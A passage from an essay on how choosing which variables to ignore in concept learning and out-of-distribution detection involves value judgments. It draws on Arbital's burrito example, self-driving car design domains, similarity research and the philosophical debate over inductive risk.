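The same question comes up when someone specifies a goal for an AI system by giving it examples. AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated it with burritos. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article from an online collection on AI alignment, gives a version in which an agent sees five burritos and five other things and then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that fits all ten examples may allow botulinum toxin in the filling, because none of the examples contained any. Showing the agent a burrito with botulinum toxin, labelled as bad, might teach it to avoid that poison, but not ricin or radioactive iodine.

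The article proposes having the agent learn a concept that is both simple and conservative, meaning that it covers as little as possible. Suppose that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also covers −1 and numbers with hundreds of digits. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" covers nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" covers only seven. A list of the four examples is narrower still, but it isn't simple, and an agent that learned "burrito" as a list of five examples could never make a sixth.

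The agent has to ignore some differences, since no two burritos have the same molecules in the same places. If all five examples came wrapped in foil, a conservative concept might require foil, which would do no harm. But if nothing in the agent's representation distinguishes poisonous food from safe food, even the narrowest concept it can form will cover both. Two burritos can produce identical images although only one is poisonous, so Arbital recommends drawing the boundary around the causes of the images instead of the images. That helps only if the agent's model of those causes includes the relevant chemistry. The chemistry is relevant because someone is going to eat the burrito. If the burrito were for a shop-window display, the agent could treat poison as a nuisance variable but would have to take colour into account.

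Conservatism also involves weighting one kind of error against another. One comment on the article suggests penalising the false-positive rate 100 times as heavily as the false-negative rate, where a false positive is a bad burrito that the agent accepts. If good and bad candidates are equally common, the agent should then reject any candidate with more than a 1/101 chance of being bad, which is the hospital's threshold for the dangerous disease. Another comment objects that the main danger is unnoticed ambiguity in the examples, which this weighting does not remove.

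A separate comment on Arbital expresses doubt that an agent will generalise the concept of a burrito as people intend. It considers instead defining a burrito as anything that a specified identification process would accept, given enough time. This would make the goal more precise, but whoever designed the process would choose the nuisance variables. For example, a process that tested only for botulinum toxin would accept a burrito containing ricin.

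Arbital also suggests that the agent could flag unusual steps in its plans, such as building a burrito with nanomachines instead of cooking one, and ask the user to check them. But the agent can flag only steps it represents as unusual, and the article warns that a powerful optimiser might find loopholes in any definition of "conservative".

### How much rain is too much?

Engineers working on self-driving cars make some of these choices before they collect any training data. Hodge and colleagues explain that the engineers first specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend to show that the car is safe. The limits they set on rainfall, wind speed and other conditions help define what will count as out of distribution.

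Suppose one team sets the limit at 10 millimetres of rain an hour and another sets it at 20. In a storm of 15 millimetres an hour, the first team's detector should raise an alarm and the second's should not, even if both teams trained on the same recordings. Tests can show how much heavy rain lengthens the braking distance or blurs the camera's view, but not how much extra danger to a cyclist is acceptable in return for fewer interrupted journeys. Choosing a limit involves an ethical judgment because the passengers get the benefit while the cyclist bears much of the risk.

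Hodge and colleagues also mention a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. The classifier may recognise neither this sign nor a rare European one, but only the European sign lies inside the car's domain, because the engineers decided that the car should work in Europe. They therefore need better training data for the rare European sign, but can deal with the Chinese one by forbidding the car to drive in China.

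The choice of sensors can also determine which variables are treated as nuisances. Hodge and colleagues describe systems that learn by acting, for which a change from day to night alters what the system observes, while a change in tyre friction alters how the car responds. Worn tyres may make no difference to the camera images, so an engineer who gives a detector only those images has treated friction as a nuisance variable, perhaps without meaning to.

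### Categories that support prediction

Some classifications are better than others regardless of anyone's values, because they allow more predictions. Knowing that an animal is a dog lets us predict a great deal about its teeth, diet and offspring, much more than knowing only that it belongs to the contrived class of dogs at night and foxes in daylight. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, an online essay, argues that a category can be wrong if it fails to capture any statistical structure in the world.

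This is a good objection to the idea that any choice of features is as good as any other. But the essay also allows for more than one such structure. Biologists group dolphins with monkeys and horses, while a sailor may group them with fish because they live in the water, and each grouping supports some predictions.

Predictive power also does not determine which features to keep. The grain in the hospital's images predicts the scanner very well but the disease only weakly. An engineer who keeps only strong predictors of disease would discard the grain, which would be a serious mistake if the disease were dangerous. But keeping every weak predictor would add irrelevant features, which make anomalies harder to detect. How weak a predictor can be and still be worth keeping depends partly on the harm it might help prevent.

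### Purposes that are not moral

A feature can also be relevant to a purpose without any ethical judgment, as people's judgments of similarity show. Medin and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the context was pets than when there was no context. Five-year-olds typically say that a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, while adults typically say that both hold water and give it back. Medin and colleagues conclude that the respects in which people compare things vary systematically, and that the process of comparison helps determine them.

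Critics of the argument from inductive risk make a related point. Wavell objected in the journal *Zygon* that Rudner had shown only that ethics affects the acceptance of hypotheses for social or medical purposes, not for advancing knowledge. Hempel thought the relevant values in pure science were reliability, breadth and systematic order. Douglas agrees that some research, such as work on beams of atoms, has no foreseeable effects on anyone outside the field.

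Choosing nuisance variables is therefore not always a value judgment. An astronomer who tells a detector to ignore the brightness of the night sky may be making a purely technical choice. But a purpose often doesn't settle which errors are acceptable. An engineer asked to find new diseases knows that disease is relevant and the scanner is not, but still has to decide how many false alarms from the scanner are worth tolerating to find one patient. When errors harm other people, choosing what to ignore becomes an ethical matter, even if the purpose is innocent. In the traffic example, deciding whether to flag women who drive buses affects people who never agreed to the operator's purpose.

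### Could the detector report everything?

Engineers could try to avoid the judgment by reporting each kind of change separately and letting the user decide what matters. The hospital's detector would then output "5% chance of a new disease, 95% chance of a new scanner" and let a doctor decide whether to raise an alarm. This resembles the view that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them.

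Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This is true, but it does not always affect the decisions based on the report. Suppose the 5% came from following up 200 grainy images and finding 10 cases of disease. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2.5% to 9%, which lies between the two thresholds of 1% and 17%. Neither decision would change within that range, so the doctor can use the estimate without worrying about how the engineer weighed the risk of getting it slightly wrong.

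Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that Rudner's argument had faults but defends its conclusion, partly by considering the form in which advisers have to report their results. Many detectors show the user a colour or a short warning instead of a probability. If the screen can show only "low", "medium" or "high", someone has to decide which word to use for a probability of 5%. A doctor who sees "low" may do nothing, which would be reasonable for the mild disease but dangerous for the other.

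The larger difficulty is that images differ in countless ways, and the engineer has to choose which of them get a line in the report. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) points out that every machine-learning system requires a commitment about which features of the world are relevant, even if nobody acknowledges it. Longer reports also cause more false alarms. If each line has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the lines are independent, a two-line report will contain at least one for about 2% of ordinary images. With 50 lines, the figure is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Bringing it back to 2% would require a rate of about 0.04% per line, and the detector would then miss more real changes.

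In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) take a similar position in reply to Brian MacGillivray, who defends a value-free ideal for risk assessment. They accept some of his criticisms of the argument from inductive risk but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Separate reports are nevertheless better than a single score when the user knows the consequences of a mistake and has time to weigh them. A doctor may know that a contagious disease is spreading nearby, which the engineer could not have known when building the detector. But when a car drives into a sudden downpour, there may be no time to consult anyone, so its engineers have to decide in advance which changes should make it slow down.
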